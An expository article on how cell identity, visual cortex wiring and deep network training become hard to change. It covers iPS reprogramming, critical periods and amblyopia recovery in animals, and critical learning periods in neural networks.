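
Takahashi and Yamanaka considered several explanations for the low yield. The factors might work only at the right dose, since raising or lowering the amount of OCT4 protein by half makes embryonic stem cells specialise. Some cells might also need a chance mutation, or a chance effect from one of the roughly 20 sites where the viruses inserted genes. Or the factors might work only on rare stem cells among the fibroblasts, but this seemed unlikely because bone marrow cells, which should include more stem cells, gave a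 similarly low yield.

According to *Deterministic versus stochastic model of reprogramming*, almost all cells begin reprogramming by turning down the genes of their original cell type and then activating some early markers of pluripotency, but only rare cells get through a second wave of changes that establishes the core pluripotency network. It is hard to explain why these cells succeed. They might differ from the rest at the outset, or all cells might have the same small chance of success at each division.

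Jacob Hanna, Jaenisch and colleagues tested this in 2009. They grew separate cultures from single mouse blood cells for months with the four factors switched on, and nearly all the cultures eventually yielded iPS cells. According to *Muse cells and induced pluripotent stem cell*, they argued that the number of cell divisions is a key factor, and that almost any mouse cell would become pluripotent given enough growth and continued exposure to the factors.

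The result describes families of cells, not individual cells. If each cell has a chance p of converting and a family includes N cells over the whole experiment, the chance that at least one converts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a family of 1,000 cells succeeds about 0.1% of the time, while a family of three million succeeds about 95% of the time. Nearly every culture can therefore produce iPS cells even though nearly every cell fails to convert. Hanna's experiment is evidence against the idea that only a small elite of starting cells can convert, but it does not show that an individual cell is likely to.

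Some cells are more likely to reprogram than others. In *Efficient Generation of iPS Cells from Skeletal Muscle Stem Cells*, researchers gave each well one mouse muscle cell that carried doxycycline-controlled copies of the four genes. Within two to three weeks, 3–10% of the wells that had received a muscle stem cell gave iPS lines, which later grew without the drug. Differentiated cells from the same tissue gave none. Hanna's result is compatible with this, because his cultures ran for months, and the descendants of a cell with a low chance of reprogramming per division could easily produce no iPS cells in three weeks.

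Among the precursors of certain white blood cells, Guo and colleagues found a still faster group that divides about every eight hours. Between 10% and 20% of these cells quickly became iPS cells, and almost all the descendants of each successful cell converted. Guo and colleagues called the cells privileged, but *Lucky iPSCs*, a commentary on their study, discusses whether they were merely lucky. The uniform success of their descendants suggests that something in the starting cell mattered, though a cell could also have passed on a lucky early change.

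Colony counts can also mislead. Cerneckis and colleagues report that families of cells compete during reprogramming and that a few come to dominate the culture, so the final number of colonies reflects growth as well as conversion.

In 2013 Yoach Rais, Hanna and colleagues reported that they could almost eliminate the wait. They reduced the amount of MBD3, a protein in a complex called NuRD that helps to keep genes silent, added the four factors and grew the cells under conditions that favour an early embryonic state. Close to 100% of mouse and human cells became pluripotent within seven days, at nearly the same pace. If this is right, the low yield of the standard recipe is largely due to one obstacle, and removing it makes reprogramming deterministic.

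In 2014 Rodrigo dos Santos, José Silva and colleagues disputed the role of MBD3. They found that deleting it from mouse neural stem cells made reprogramming less efficient, and that raising its level helped in some settings. Hanna's group replied in 2018 that cells with no MBD3 at all stop dividing, which would hide any benefit of removing it. They deleted a different part of the NuRD complex, GATAD2A, and again reported near-complete reprogramming of mouse cells, this time within eight days.

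Differences in cell type and in how much of the protein remained may explain part of the disagreement, and Cerneckis and colleagues describe NuRD's effect as context-dependent. The high yields are evidence against the idea that most specialised cells are inherently unable to return to pluripotency, but they don't establish that removing one repressor makes every cell reprogram.

Eggs seem to reprogram nuclei more uniformly than the four factors do. In *Deterministic nuclear reprogramming of mammalian nuclei to a totipotency-like state*, researchers injected about 500 mouse nuclei at a time into frog oocytes. Within 48 hours, the activity of genes that respond to the oocyte had changed in similar ways in nuclei from embryonic stem cells, fibroblasts and muscle precursors. Because the oocytes do not divide, the experiment tested gene activity and could not show whether the nuclei would support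 an embryo. Gurdon's figures suggest that a nucleus can respond to an egg and still fail to support an embryo.

### The brakes on cell division

If reprogramming depends on repeated cell divisions, anything that stops a cell from dividing will also stop it from reprogramming. Forcing growth-promoting genes such as *c-Myc* to be active can trigger safeguards that halt division and protect the body from cancer. Two of these safeguards come from a single stretch of DNA, the INK4a/ARF region. Reimann, Lee and Schmitt (2024), in *Cellular senescence*, describe how one of them, p16INK4a, blocks the enzymes that push a cell towards copying its DNA. The other, ARF, activates p53, a protein that stops the cell from dividing through a second blocker, p21.

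In 2009 Han Li, Manuel Serrano and colleagues reported that suppressing this region made reprogramming faster and produced more colonies. ARF was the main obstacle in mouse cells and INK4a in human ones. Cells from old mice, in which the region is more active, reprogrammed less well, and suppressing it restored their yield. In Hanna's cultures, inhibiting p53 and p21 sped up the appearance of iPS cells in proportion to the extra cell division. This suggests that these genes hinder reprogramming mainly by limiting cell division, which gives a family of cells fewer chances to reprogram.

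In 2009, Rosa Marión, Maria Blasco and colleagues found that p53 normally kills cells with damaged DNA during reprogramming. Without p53, these cells became iPS cells but kept the damage and abnormal chromosomes. Kanherkar and colleagues list suppressing p53 among the routine improvements to reprogramming, but for medical use, a higher yield of damaged cells may be worse than a low yield.

Senescent cells are harder to reprogram because they have stopped dividing and normally ignore signals to resume. In 2011 Laure Lapasset, Jean-Marc Lemaitre and colleagues added NANOG and LIN28 to Yamanaka's four factors and obtained iPS cells from senescent human cells, which had seemed impossible to reprogram, and from cells of people about 100 years old. The protective ends of the chromosomes, which shorten with age, had returned to the length found in embryonic stem cells. Cells grown from these iPS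 cells also appeared rejuvenated.

Reimann and colleagues argue that the evidence that most kinds of senescence are permanent is weak. They also distinguish leaving senescence from undoing it. For example, a senescent cell that resumes dividing after losing p53 keeps some of the marks it acquired and can grow unusually aggressively. Lapasset's cells returned fully to pluripotency, which seems to have removed more of these marks. It is uncertain how much more, because Li, Zou and Kang (2025) write in *Decoding Aging through iPSC Reprogramming* that iPS cells from old donors tend to become senescent early.

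### Traces of the former cell

A reprogrammed cell line can pass the standard tests for pluripotency and still differ from embryonic stem cells. Takahashi and Yamanaka noticed this in their first lines, which still had some methyl groups on the control regions of *Oct4* and *Nanog*. In 2010, two groups showed that some of the differences depend on the tissue the cells came from.

Kitai Kim, George Daley and colleagues compared mouse iPS cells from different adult tissues. Cells grown only briefly after reprogramming kept DNA methylation patterns typical of their old tissue. They specialised more readily into related cell types and less readily into others. Control stem cells made by nuclear transfer were closer to ordinary embryonic stem cells, which suggests that an egg clears the old marks more thoroughly than the four factors do, although it succeeds with few nuclei.

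Jose Polo, Konrad Hochedlinger and colleagues found the same dependence on origin in iPS cells from mouse fibroblasts, blood cells and muscle cells, but the differences largely faded as the lines kept growing. Each cell could have gradually lost its old marks, or cells with fewer marks could have outgrown the others. The fading alone does not show which occurred, and in the second case the culture would lose the marks even though most of its original cells never did.

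Reports on human cells are less consistent. *Muse cells and induced pluripotent stem cell* cites a study by Nishino and colleagues in which human iPS cells became more like embryonic stem cells during prolonged culture, as their DNA gained new methyl groups at random. Li and colleagues describe some studies in which the memory fades and others in which tissue-specific methylation persists even after long culture. They attribute much of the disagreement to differences in methods.

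Some of the differences are errors that arose during reprogramming, not memories of the old tissue. If an iPS cell shares a mark with its donor cell and embryonic stem cells lack it, the mark is probably a remnant. If neither the donor nor embryonic stem cells have it, reprogramming or later culture probably introduced it. In one comparison that Honig and Murrell review, human iPS cells from several tissues had large patches of abnormal hydroxymethylation near the ends of their chromosomes, which embryonic stem cells did not have. Hydroxymethylation is the chemical form that methyl groups take while TET enzymes are removing them.

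Whether this memory is harmful depends on what the cells are for. iPS cells made from blood form blood more easily than those made from fibroblasts, which is useful for making blood but a nuisance for making nerve cells. Li and colleagues warn that misdirected cells could malfunction in a patient.

Researchers have tried several ways to remove this memory. Kim and colleagues reset it in mouse cells by letting the iPS cells specialise and then reprogramming them again, or by treating them with drugs that alter chromatin. A more direct approach is to imitate the embryo, which strips most of the methyl groups from its DNA soon after fertilisation. Cells from this early period are called naive, while standard human stem cell cultures resemble a slightly later stage, called primed. In 2014 Kanherkar and colleagues expected that growing cells in the naive state would probably resolve both the memory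 and the biased differentiation.

Sam Buckberry, Ryan Lister and colleagues tested a version of this in 2023 by following DNA methylation in human cells during reprogramming. Abnormal methylation appeared about midway through the standard, primed route, while cells on the naive route began losing methyl groups early. The team then briefly exposed cells to naive conditions before returning them to primed culture. The memory had been concentrated in tightly packed regions of the genome that differed with the cell of origin, and the treatment reset these regions to resemble those of embryonic stem cells. It did not disrupt imprinting, the marks that distinguish the maternal copy of a gene from the paternal copy. The main comparison used cells with the same genetic background, so inherited differences between donors cannot explain the improvement.

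The treated iPS cells also specialised about as efficiently as embryonic stem cells. This is stronger evidence than a similar methylation pattern because it shows what the cells can do. The traces left by ordinary reprogramming therefore depend partly on the method used, and taking the cells through an earlier developmental state can remove much of what remains.

No such treatment restores DNA that the cell has rearranged. Each T cell, a kind of white blood cell, cuts and joins the genes for its receptor as it matures, and the result determines which target it recognises. *Establishment of induced pluripotent stem cells from normal B cells* describes iPS cells made from human T cells that recognised HIV or a melanoma protein. The iPS cells kept the original receptor rearrangement. This is useful because the T cells that researchers then made from them killed cells bearing the same target.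 The rearrangement is also strong evidence that a fully specialised cell can be reprogrammed, since a stem cell hidden in the sample would not have carried that receptor gene.

### Other ways back

The viruses used in the original method leave extra genes in the cell's DNA, including *c-Myc*, which promotes cancer. Chemical reprogramming avoids this problem. In 2013 researchers reprogrammed mouse fibroblasts with seven small molecules and no added genes, as Kanherkar and colleagues describe, and in 2022 Hongkui Deng's group did the same with human cells, using a different mixture in stages. Some of the chemicals used in reprogramming act directly on chromatin. Valproic acid, for example, blocks enzymes that remove acetyl groups from histones, which keeps the chromatin looser. These results suggest that a cell can leave its old state without added transcription factors. It still has to switch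 on its own pluripotency genes and keep them on after the chemicals are gone.

A cell can also change type without becoming pluripotent, which biologists call direct conversion. Adding the transcription factor C/EBPα turns precursors of antibody-producing blood cells into macrophages, cells that engulf microbes. Adding Ascl1 turns mouse fibroblasts into neurons. In living mice, three other factors turned digestive cells in the pancreas into cells resembling those that make insulin. In Waddington's picture, the ball crosses a ridge between two valleys without returning to the top.

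Direct conversion is faster and avoids the risk of tumours from leftover pluripotent cells. However, pluripotent cells multiply almost without limit, and *Cell Fate Reprogramming in the Era of Cancer Immunotherapy* notes that passing through pluripotency also erases marks of ageing and exhaustion. Chromatin still constrains direct conversion. Honig and Murrell report that, in an experiment that used the enzyme TET3 to drive the conversion of mouse fibroblasts into neurons, blocking TET3 sharply reduced conversion.

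The third alternative is partial reprogramming, in which researchers switch on the factors only briefly, hoping to remove signs of age while the cell keeps its identity. One measure of age is an epigenetic clock, which estimates a person's age from methyl groups at selected places in the DNA. One such clock uses 353 places and has a typical error of less than four years, according to *A ride through the epigenetic landscape* (de Lima Camillo and Quinlan, 2021). Embryonic stem cells score slightly below zero. Li and colleagues report that a short exposure to the factors lowers the score of aged human fibroblasts while the cells keep typical fibroblast proteins.

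In the best-known animal experiment, Ocampo and colleagues used mice with a mutation that makes them age prematurely. They switched on the four factors for two days, left them off for five, and repeated the cycle. Li and colleagues reported a 30% gain in lifespan. Such mice are a poor model of normal ageing, and a younger score on a clock does not prove that a tissue works better. When researchers kept the factors on for longer in other mice, some cells became fully pluripotent and formed tumours of mixed tissue, according to Kanherkar and colleagues.

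Fibroblasts need about 12 days of exposure to become iPS cells, which explains why a short pulse can be safe. This requirement does not explain why signs of age should change before identity does, and the same threshold may not apply to every cell type in a living body. Cells that reprogram quickly, like Guo's blood precursors, could commit during a pulse that leaves their neighbours unchanged.

Life Biosciences announced plans to start the first human trial of partial reprogramming in 2026. Its treatment uses a drug to switch on three genes, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, and omits c-MYC. The company chose patients with optic nerve damage because the eye can be treated without exposing most of the body.

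## Critical periods in animal vision and how they can be reopened

The brain's wiring can also become hard to change, although no cell changes type. If one of a kitten's eyes stays closed for the first three months of life, the kitten cannot see with it afterwards and recovers very little, even though the eye is healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long does no such damage. A critical period is an early window in which a temporary deficit does lasting harm that it would not do later. In neuroscience, plasticity is the ability of connections between nerve cells to change with experience.

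Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel began this work in the early 1960s, partly because doctors had noticed that children born with a cataract, a clouded lens, often see poorly even after it is removed, while adults who have had cataracts for many years see normally after surgery. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, attributes the difference to changes in the child's brain during the critical period.

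### Closing one eye

Wiesel and Hubel sewed the lids of one eye shut in cats, a procedure called monocular deprivation, which researchers have since adapted to neural networks. The closed lid lets through about a third of the light but no shapes. They recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In a normal cat, more than four in five of these cells respond to either eye. After early closure, most responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

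The problem was in the connections to the cortex. Signals from the retina pass through a relay station deep in the brain, and the relay cells serving the closed eye were small but still responded briskly. In the cortical layer where the relay cells' fibres end, a monkey's two eyes normally have alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. After one eye had been closed, the open eye's bands were wider and the closed eye's had shrunk to thin strips.

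Hubel and Wiesel (1970) reported in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* that kittens suddenly become susceptible to the effects of closing one eye near the start of the fourth week. This susceptibility ends at three to four months. Macaque monkeys are most sensitive in their first six weeks, when a few days of closure substantially change the responses of cortical cells. Over the next few months, a marked change takes several weeks of closure, and in the second year any change takes months. One eye of a six-year-old monkey was kept closed for a year and a half with no obvious effect on the cortex. For humans, Wiesel estimated that the period ends between the ages of 5 and 10, with the greatest sensitivity in the first year.

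In *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens*, Wiesel and Hubel tested whether the damage was permanent. They raised seven kittens with one or both eyes closed for three months, then opened a closed eye. In four of them they also closed the good eye to force the animal to use the other one. The kittens learned to follow large objects at times but kept bumping into chair legs. In one cat that had spent three months seeing only through the deprived eye, 45 of 54 cortical cells still responded only to the other eye. Wiesel and Hubel suggested that lost connections might be unable to re-form properly, or that the kittens might have been too old to recover.

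Later experiments on monkeys supported the second explanation. The researchers closed one eye soon after birth, then opened it and closed the other at different ages.

| Age at the switch | Cortical cells afterwards | Input bands of the eye closed first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | nearly all respond only to the eye closed first | wider than normal in the lower part of the layer, still shrunken in the upper part |
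| 6 weeks | nearly all respond only to the eye closed first | about normal in the lower part, still shrunken in the upper part |
| 1 year | nearly all still respond only to the other eye | still shrunken |

Lost connections can therefore re-form if the switch comes early enough. Damage remains possible after repair no longer is, since closing an eye for the first time at one year still shifted the responses of many cells. The upper and lower parts of the input layer receive fibres from different types of relay cell, so even one small area of cortex has more than one critical period.

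Animals recover much less when both eyes are simply left open than when they are forced to use the deprived eye. One monkey had an eye closed for only nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained the use of the eye, but could resolve only about half as much detail with it as with the other, and most of its cortical cells still did not respond to that eye.

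### Competition between the eyes

The damage from closing one eye seems to come from competition between the eyes rather than from lack of use. In kittens with both eyes closed for three months, Wiesel and Hubel found that 73% of cortical cells still responded to light patterns, and 41% did so normally. Rainer Guillery made a small wound in the retina of a kitten's open eye, which removed the closed eye's competitor in one patch of the visual field. The closed eye's relay cells for that patch grew to normal size, while those outside it shrank as usual.

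The timing of signals from the two eyes also matters. When the researchers cut an eye muscle in young monkeys to produce a squint, both eyes could see but no longer looked at the same thing. Three of four monkeys kept normal acuity in each eye, but almost none of their cortical cells responded to both eyes, and these monkeys could not fuse the two images.

A rule that the theorists Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed in 1982 accounts for much of this. Let w be the strength of one eye's connection to a cortical cell, x the signal from that eye and y the cell's total response. The connection then changes in proportion to

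x · y · (y − θ),

where the threshold θ is the recent average of y². An eye's connection grows if the eye is active while the cell responds above the threshold, and shrinks if the eye is active while the cell responds below it. If the eye is completely silent, its connection does not change.

Suppose both connections start at 0.5. When the two eyes send a signal of 1 together, y = 1 and θ = 1, so nothing changes. If one eye is then closed, it still sends random noise, say 0.2, at moments when the open eye is quiet. If the open eye's signals and the noise are equally common, the cell responds with 0.5 to the open eye and 0.1 to the noise, and θ is 0.13. The open eye's connection grows because 0.5 is above θ, and the closed eye's shrinks because 0.1 is below it. As the gap between the connections widens, θ rises and the closed eye's connection weakens faster.

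If the eye reopens when the strengths are 0.9 and 0.1, the two signals again arrive together and add up to a response of 1. The threshold is also 1, so the imbalance stays. This is hysteresis, and it fits the kittens whose reopened eye hardly recovered. But the rule doesn't depend on age, so on its own it predicts the same damage in an adult. Something in the adult cortex must prevent these changes or greatly slow them.

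### What opens and closes the window

Age alone does not end the critical period, when visual experience has the most effect. Animals raised in the dark stay susceptible for longer, so visual experience evidently helps to end the period. Erchova, Vasalauskaite and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*, describe the delay in dark-raised animals as an established finding.

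Takao Hensch and others developed an account that centres on inhibitory cells, which release the chemical GABA and make other cells less likely to fire. *Brain Plasticity and Disease* reviews the main evidence. Mice that lack one of the enzymes for making GABA show no shift between the eyes after one eye closes. Diazepam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, restores the shift. In mice that overproduce a growth factor called BDNF, inhibition matures sooner and the critical period comes earlier.

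Inhibition may be necessary because it makes a cell's firing more selective. Before the critical period begins, many cells in a mouse's visual cortex keep firing after an image disappears. Under a rule like the one above, a cell still responding to the last image would strengthen or weaken connections that had nothing to do with its response.

As the cortex matures, sugar-coated proteins called chondroitin sulphate proteoglycans gather outside the cells into perineuronal nets, meshes that wrap mainly around one type of inhibitory cell. These nets are involved in ending the critical period. Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002) found in *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex* that the nets formed as the critical period ended, and that rearing animals in the dark delayed their formation.

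Chondroitin sulphate, which the nets contain, also seems necessary to open the critical period. *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* reports that in mice without normal chondroitin sulphate, inhibitory cells stayed immature and closing an eye had little effect. After the mice received diazepam, closing an eye shifted the responses of cortical cells as much in adults over 60 days old as in 24-day-old animals. These adults had passed the usual age limit without ever going through a critical period, so the limit depends on the state of the circuit.

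Too little inhibition prevents the critical period from opening, but Harauzov, Spolidoro and colleagues (2010) showed in *Reducing Intracortical Inhibition in the Adult Visual Cortex Promotes Ocular Dominance Plasticity* that lowering inhibition in adults restores plasticity. These findings are usually taken to mean that plasticity is greatest at an intermediate level of inhibition, which a young brain passes through and an adult brain has exceeded.

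### Reopening the window in adults

Even without treatment, the critical period can end less sharply than its name suggests. Lehmann and Löwel (2008), in *Age-Dependent Ocular Dominance Plasticity in Adult Mice*, closed one eye in mice of different ages. Four days of closure is enough to shift the balance between the eyes in young mice but not in adults. Seven days produced a pronounced shift at 90 to 100 days of age and a much weaker one at 109 to 158 days. Mice older than 208 days showed no shift, even after 14 days of closure. Testing only four-day closures would therefore place the end of the period too early.

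Pizzorusso and colleagues showed that the window can be reopened in an adult brain well after it has closed. They treated the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase ABC, an enzyme that digests the sugar chains in the nets, and then closed one eye. The cells' responses shifted towards the open eye, as they would in a young animal. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* calls the resulting plasticity modest, and notes that an earlier group had reopened the window in adult cats by injecting immature astrocytes, the brain's support cells.

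Other treatments work in rodents. *Visual Cortex Plasticity* lists long-term use of the antidepressant fluoxetine, food restriction, a more stimulating cage and a period in the dark, all of which reduce inhibition relative to excitation. The darkness has to last at least ten uninterrupted days, which may be why a single week only slightly sped up recovery in the young mice that Erchova and colleagues tested. Valproic acid, which helps to reprogram cells, also restored a full shift between the eyes in adult mice, according to *Remodeling of retrotransposon elements during epigenetic induction of adult visual cortical plasticity*. The mice's nerve cells did not become another type of cell.

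Reopening the critical period is different from repairing the damage. In 2026 researchers at Wenzhou Medical University closed one eye of adult mice for a week while giving them TAK-063, a drug that blocks the enzyme PDE10A. According to Gazeta.Ru's *Разработанная учеными таблетка вернула взрослым детскую пластичность зрения* (2026), the balance shifted towards the open eye and the closed eye lost acuity, so the drug had made the adults vulnerable again. Without the drug, a week of closure had no effect on mice three to four months old, which seems to conflict with Lehmann and Löwel's result at 90 to 100 days. The two groups measured the responses in different ways, so each could be right about its own measure.

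The reopened cortex also needs the right experience to repair old damage. In a later experiment, researchers gave the net-digesting enzyme to adult rats that had lost the use of one eye when young, and closed the good eye during treatment. The balance between the eyes, acuity and the density of spines, the small outgrowths on which nerve cells receive signals, all returned to normal.

### Recovery from amblyopia in adult animals

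Amblyopia, or lazy eye, is the human form of this damage. Doctors treat it by correcting the weak eye and covering the good one, but this is largely ineffective after the age of about 10. Even so, some adults who lose their good eye to injury or disease begin to see better with the weak one. The good eye might have been suppressing signals that the weak eye was already sending, or its absence might allow the weak eye's connections to grow.

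Mark Bear's laboratory at MIT and its collaborators tested these explanations in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (2021). They closed one eye of each mouse on day 26 and kept it closed until day 47, about two weeks past the end of the window, which halved the cortical response to that eye. They then injected the good eye once with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocked all signals from that eye for about two days. Responses to the weak eye rose to the level of untreated mice and stayed there for weeks after the good eye had recovered. This favours growth, since the effect of lifting suppression alone would have ended when the good eye's signals returned. Cats also showed lasting recovery. In mice, closing the lid of the good eye for a week raised the responses too, but the gain faded.

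The rule may explain why silencing the good eye does more for the weak eye than closing the good eye's lid. If the good eye's connection has a strength of 0.9 and the weak eye's has 0.1, silencing the good eye drops the response to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.01, so the weak connection grows until it reaches 1. When the good eye returns, the total is too high, and both connections shrink by the same amount, to 0.45 for the good eye and 0.55 for the weak one. A closed eye keeps sending noise, which holds the threshold higher.

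In November 2025 the laboratory reported a result that the simple rule does not predict, since under that rule a silent eye should leave its connection unchanged. According to MIT News' *MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia*, the researchers silenced the weak eye itself for two days in mice, and a week later the cortex received about equal input from the two eyes. Silencing either retina makes relay cells fire in synchronised bursts, much as they do before birth, so the cortex still receives signals. When the researchers removed the calcium channel that the bursts depend on, silencing the good eye no longer helped.

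The 2025 experiment did not include behavioural tests of sight, and nobody has yet reported silencing only the weak eye in another species. Results in other species matter because several treatments that work well in rodents have been disappointing in cats, as *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* points out. Silencing the good eye has stronger support. Live Science's *Injecting anesthetic into a 'lazy eye' may correct it, early study suggests* mentions similar results in monkeys. In *Rapid recovery from the effects of early monocular deprivation* (Mitchell, Duffy and colleagues, 2016), silencing both retinas fully restored the weak eye's acuity in kittens about three months old.

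An incomplete treatment may make later treatment less effective. In *The influence of prior brief occlusion therapy*, Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2026) covered the good eye of amblyopic kittens for two to three weeks. They measured acuity by the finest stripes the kittens could see. The weak eye averaged 2.57 cycles per degree in seven kittens that received only this treatment, but 1.44 in six that had also received three days of it earlier. The good eyes mostly reached 5 to 7, so neither group recovered fully. With 13 animals the result is tentative, but it agrees with trials in which children whose earlier treatment had failed improved less than previously untreated children.

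### Sight after late cataract surgery

Children who have surgery years late for cataracts in both eyes offer the closest human test. Project Prakash, an Indian programme that combines treatment with research, had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400 when *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* described it.

Many of these children gain some sight, but a large minority do not. *Management of Bilateral Congenital and Juvenile Cataracts in a Low-Income Country* compared vision before and after surgery using the World Health Organization's broad classes. Of 182 eyes, 93 moved to a better class and 63 stayed in the same one. Of the 110 eyes that were blind before surgery, 62 improved. The group included children whose lenses clouded after birth, some of whom may have seen clearly during the most sensitive months. Cataracts in both eyes also leave neither eye with an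 advantage over the other, so the results probably overstate how much surgery helps a child born with one clouded eye. For such children, patching the good eye achieves little if treatment starts after the first year.

Coarse abilities return more readily than fine ones. Wiesel and Hubel's kittens came to follow large objects but never regained visual placing, the reflex of stretching out the paws towards an approaching surface. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* tested five newly sighted patients aged 7 to 20, a month after surgery, and found that a turn of the head helped them work out where someone else was looking. A head turn is visible even with poor acuity, whereas eye direction is a much finer detail.

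## Critical learning periods in deep networks

An artificial neural network has no inhibitory cells that mature and become surrounded by perineuronal nets, so if a temporary deficit early in training still does lasting harm, the cause has to lie in the learning process. Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported such harm in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017; published at a conference in 2019), and later studies build on their paper.

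### Training on blurred images

Achille and colleagues trained a network to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, into ten classes such as cats and ships. The network was convolutional, meaning that each unit in its early layers responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, in a small patch of the image. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which keeps the overall shapes and colours but destroys the fine detail. They trained the network on only blurred images for the first t epochs, or passes through the training data, and then on sharp images for another 160 epochs. A control network trained only on sharp images also received 160 epochs.

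When the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times as many errors. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the blur to 40 epochs and varied when it started. The blur did the most harm when it began near epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing quickly, and little or none when it began after accuracy had levelled off.

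Part of the damage was visible in the first-layer weights. Networks trained on sharp images developed filters that respond to fine detail, while those trained on blurred images developed only smooth filters. If the blur was removed too late, the filters stayed smooth even after all the epochs of training on sharp images.

The effect also appeared in a non-convolutional network trained to read handwritten digits, and in ResNet-18, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. It was stronger in deeper networks. Changing the training algorithm made little difference. In the main runs, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch. With a constant rate, the critical period lasted longer but did not disappear.

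They concluded that no amount of further training can overcome such a deficit, but they had tested only 160 more epochs, at the learning rates they chose.

### Why flips and noise do less harm than blur

Networks that spent the first part of training on upside-down images or shuffled class labels soon caught up with the control once the researchers restored the normal images or labels. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures at every scale, so the early layers learn much the same filters as they would from upright images. Shuffled labels affect mainly the last layer, which has to relearn which pattern goes with which name.

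Replacing the images with random noise caused lasting harm, but less than blurring them did. Each noise image kept a fixed label, so the network could still reduce its training error by memorising the pairs, but it learned nothing true or false about photographs. From blurred photographs, it learned real features of the classes but also learned, wrongly, that images contain no fine structure. Achille and colleagues compare training on noise to raising an animal in the dark, which does less damage than distorting its vision.

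### Fisher information

To see what changed inside the network, the researchers measured how strongly its predictions depended on its weights. Let p_w(y|x) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to class y for image x. Some weights hardly affect these probabilities, and an experimenter could delete them without much consequence. Fisher information measures this dependence. Added up over all the weights, it is

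tr F = E_x E_{y ~ p_w(y|x)} ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖².

The expression inside the bars lists how quickly the logarithm of a class's probability changes with each weight. The formula squares and sums these slopes, then averages the result over the images and over classes sampled from the network's own predictions. If a weight has Fisher information F, changing it by a small amount δ shifts the predictions by about ½Fδ², measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

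During training on sharp images, total Fisher information rose steeply in the early epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off, while accuracy was still improving slightly. Sensitivity to a temporary blur rose and fell at about the same times. The researchers describe this as memorisation followed by consolidation, in which the network discards unneeded connections.

Achille and colleagues also compared how information was distributed across the layers. A network trained on sharp images held most of its information in the middle layers, while one trained on blurred images relied on the top layers, which combine patterns from the whole image. When the blur ended early, information moved back towards the middle layers. When it lasted 100 epochs, the distribution hardly changed afterwards. They call this ability to redistribute information "information plasticity" and claim that a network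 loses it as the consolidation phase begins.

A fall in Fisher information is weak evidence by itself that a network has lost the ability to learn, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose a network gives the answer "cat" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at w = 0, where the network is guessing, and 0.045 at w = 3, where p is 0.95. The information has dropped by more than 80% because the network has become confident. If the correct label changes to "not cat", the slope that drives learning is 0.95 at w = 3, compared with 0.5 at w = 0, so the confident network responds more strongly to the new label. Low Fisher information means that small changes to the weights barely affect the present predictions, but the network may still be able to learn different ones. The evidence that the ability to learn was lost comes from the blur experiments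 and the comparison of layers.

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* suggests a geometric explanation, since Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss landscape. In this account, the network passes through narrow, highly curved regions early in training before entering a wide valley, and if the data change after that, it is trapped there. The paper casts doubt on the simpler idea that blurred images push the network into one bad valley. If that were the cause, each network would either escape completely or not at all, but the damage grew smoothly with the time spent training on blurred images.

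The work above describes critical periods after they have occurred. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that the original work did not establish the epoch at which the period emerges, and proposes detecting it during training from a simple running estimate of how well the network generalises.

### Two pathways in a linear network

Ordinary deep networks have many features that might cause a critical period, from the learning-rate schedule to units that stop responding. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) removed nearly all of them. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. The product of these matrices is itself a single matrix, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new, but they change how it learns.

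Their network has two pathways, a and b, which stand for the two eyes. Each pathway has D layers of weights, and the output is the sum of what the two produce:

y = (W_a^D ⋯ W_a^1 + W_b^D ⋯ W_b^1) x.

With suitable starting weights, the task separates into independent features, each with a strength S that the network has to reach. Let A and B be the contributions of the two pathways to one feature, so that the network has learned it when A + B = S. Within pathway a, let p be the strength of the feature in the last layer and q its strength in each of the others, which makes A = q^(D−1)·p. Gradient descent then gives, in suitable units of time,

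dq/dt = q^(D−2)·p·(S − A − B) and dp/dt = q^(D−1)·(S − A − B).

If all the layers start equally strong, these two equations combine into one:

dA/dt = D·A^(2 − 2/D)·(S − A − B).

The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. The last factor, which appears in both equations, is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. The factor before it depends on the pathway's own size, so in deep networks a pathway that is already ahead has an advantage.

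This advantage can become large even from a small head start. Suppose S is 10, both pathways start at 0.01, and pathway b is blocked only until pathway a reaches 0.02. Pathway b is then unblocked, and both learn until A + B = 10.

| Layers per pathway | Final share of pathway a | Final share of pathway b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

With one layer, both pathways grow at the same speed, so the original difference of 0.01 never widens. With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio between them stays at two to one. With three or more, growth increases more than proportionally with size, so the larger pathway learns almost the whole feature before the other has grown much.

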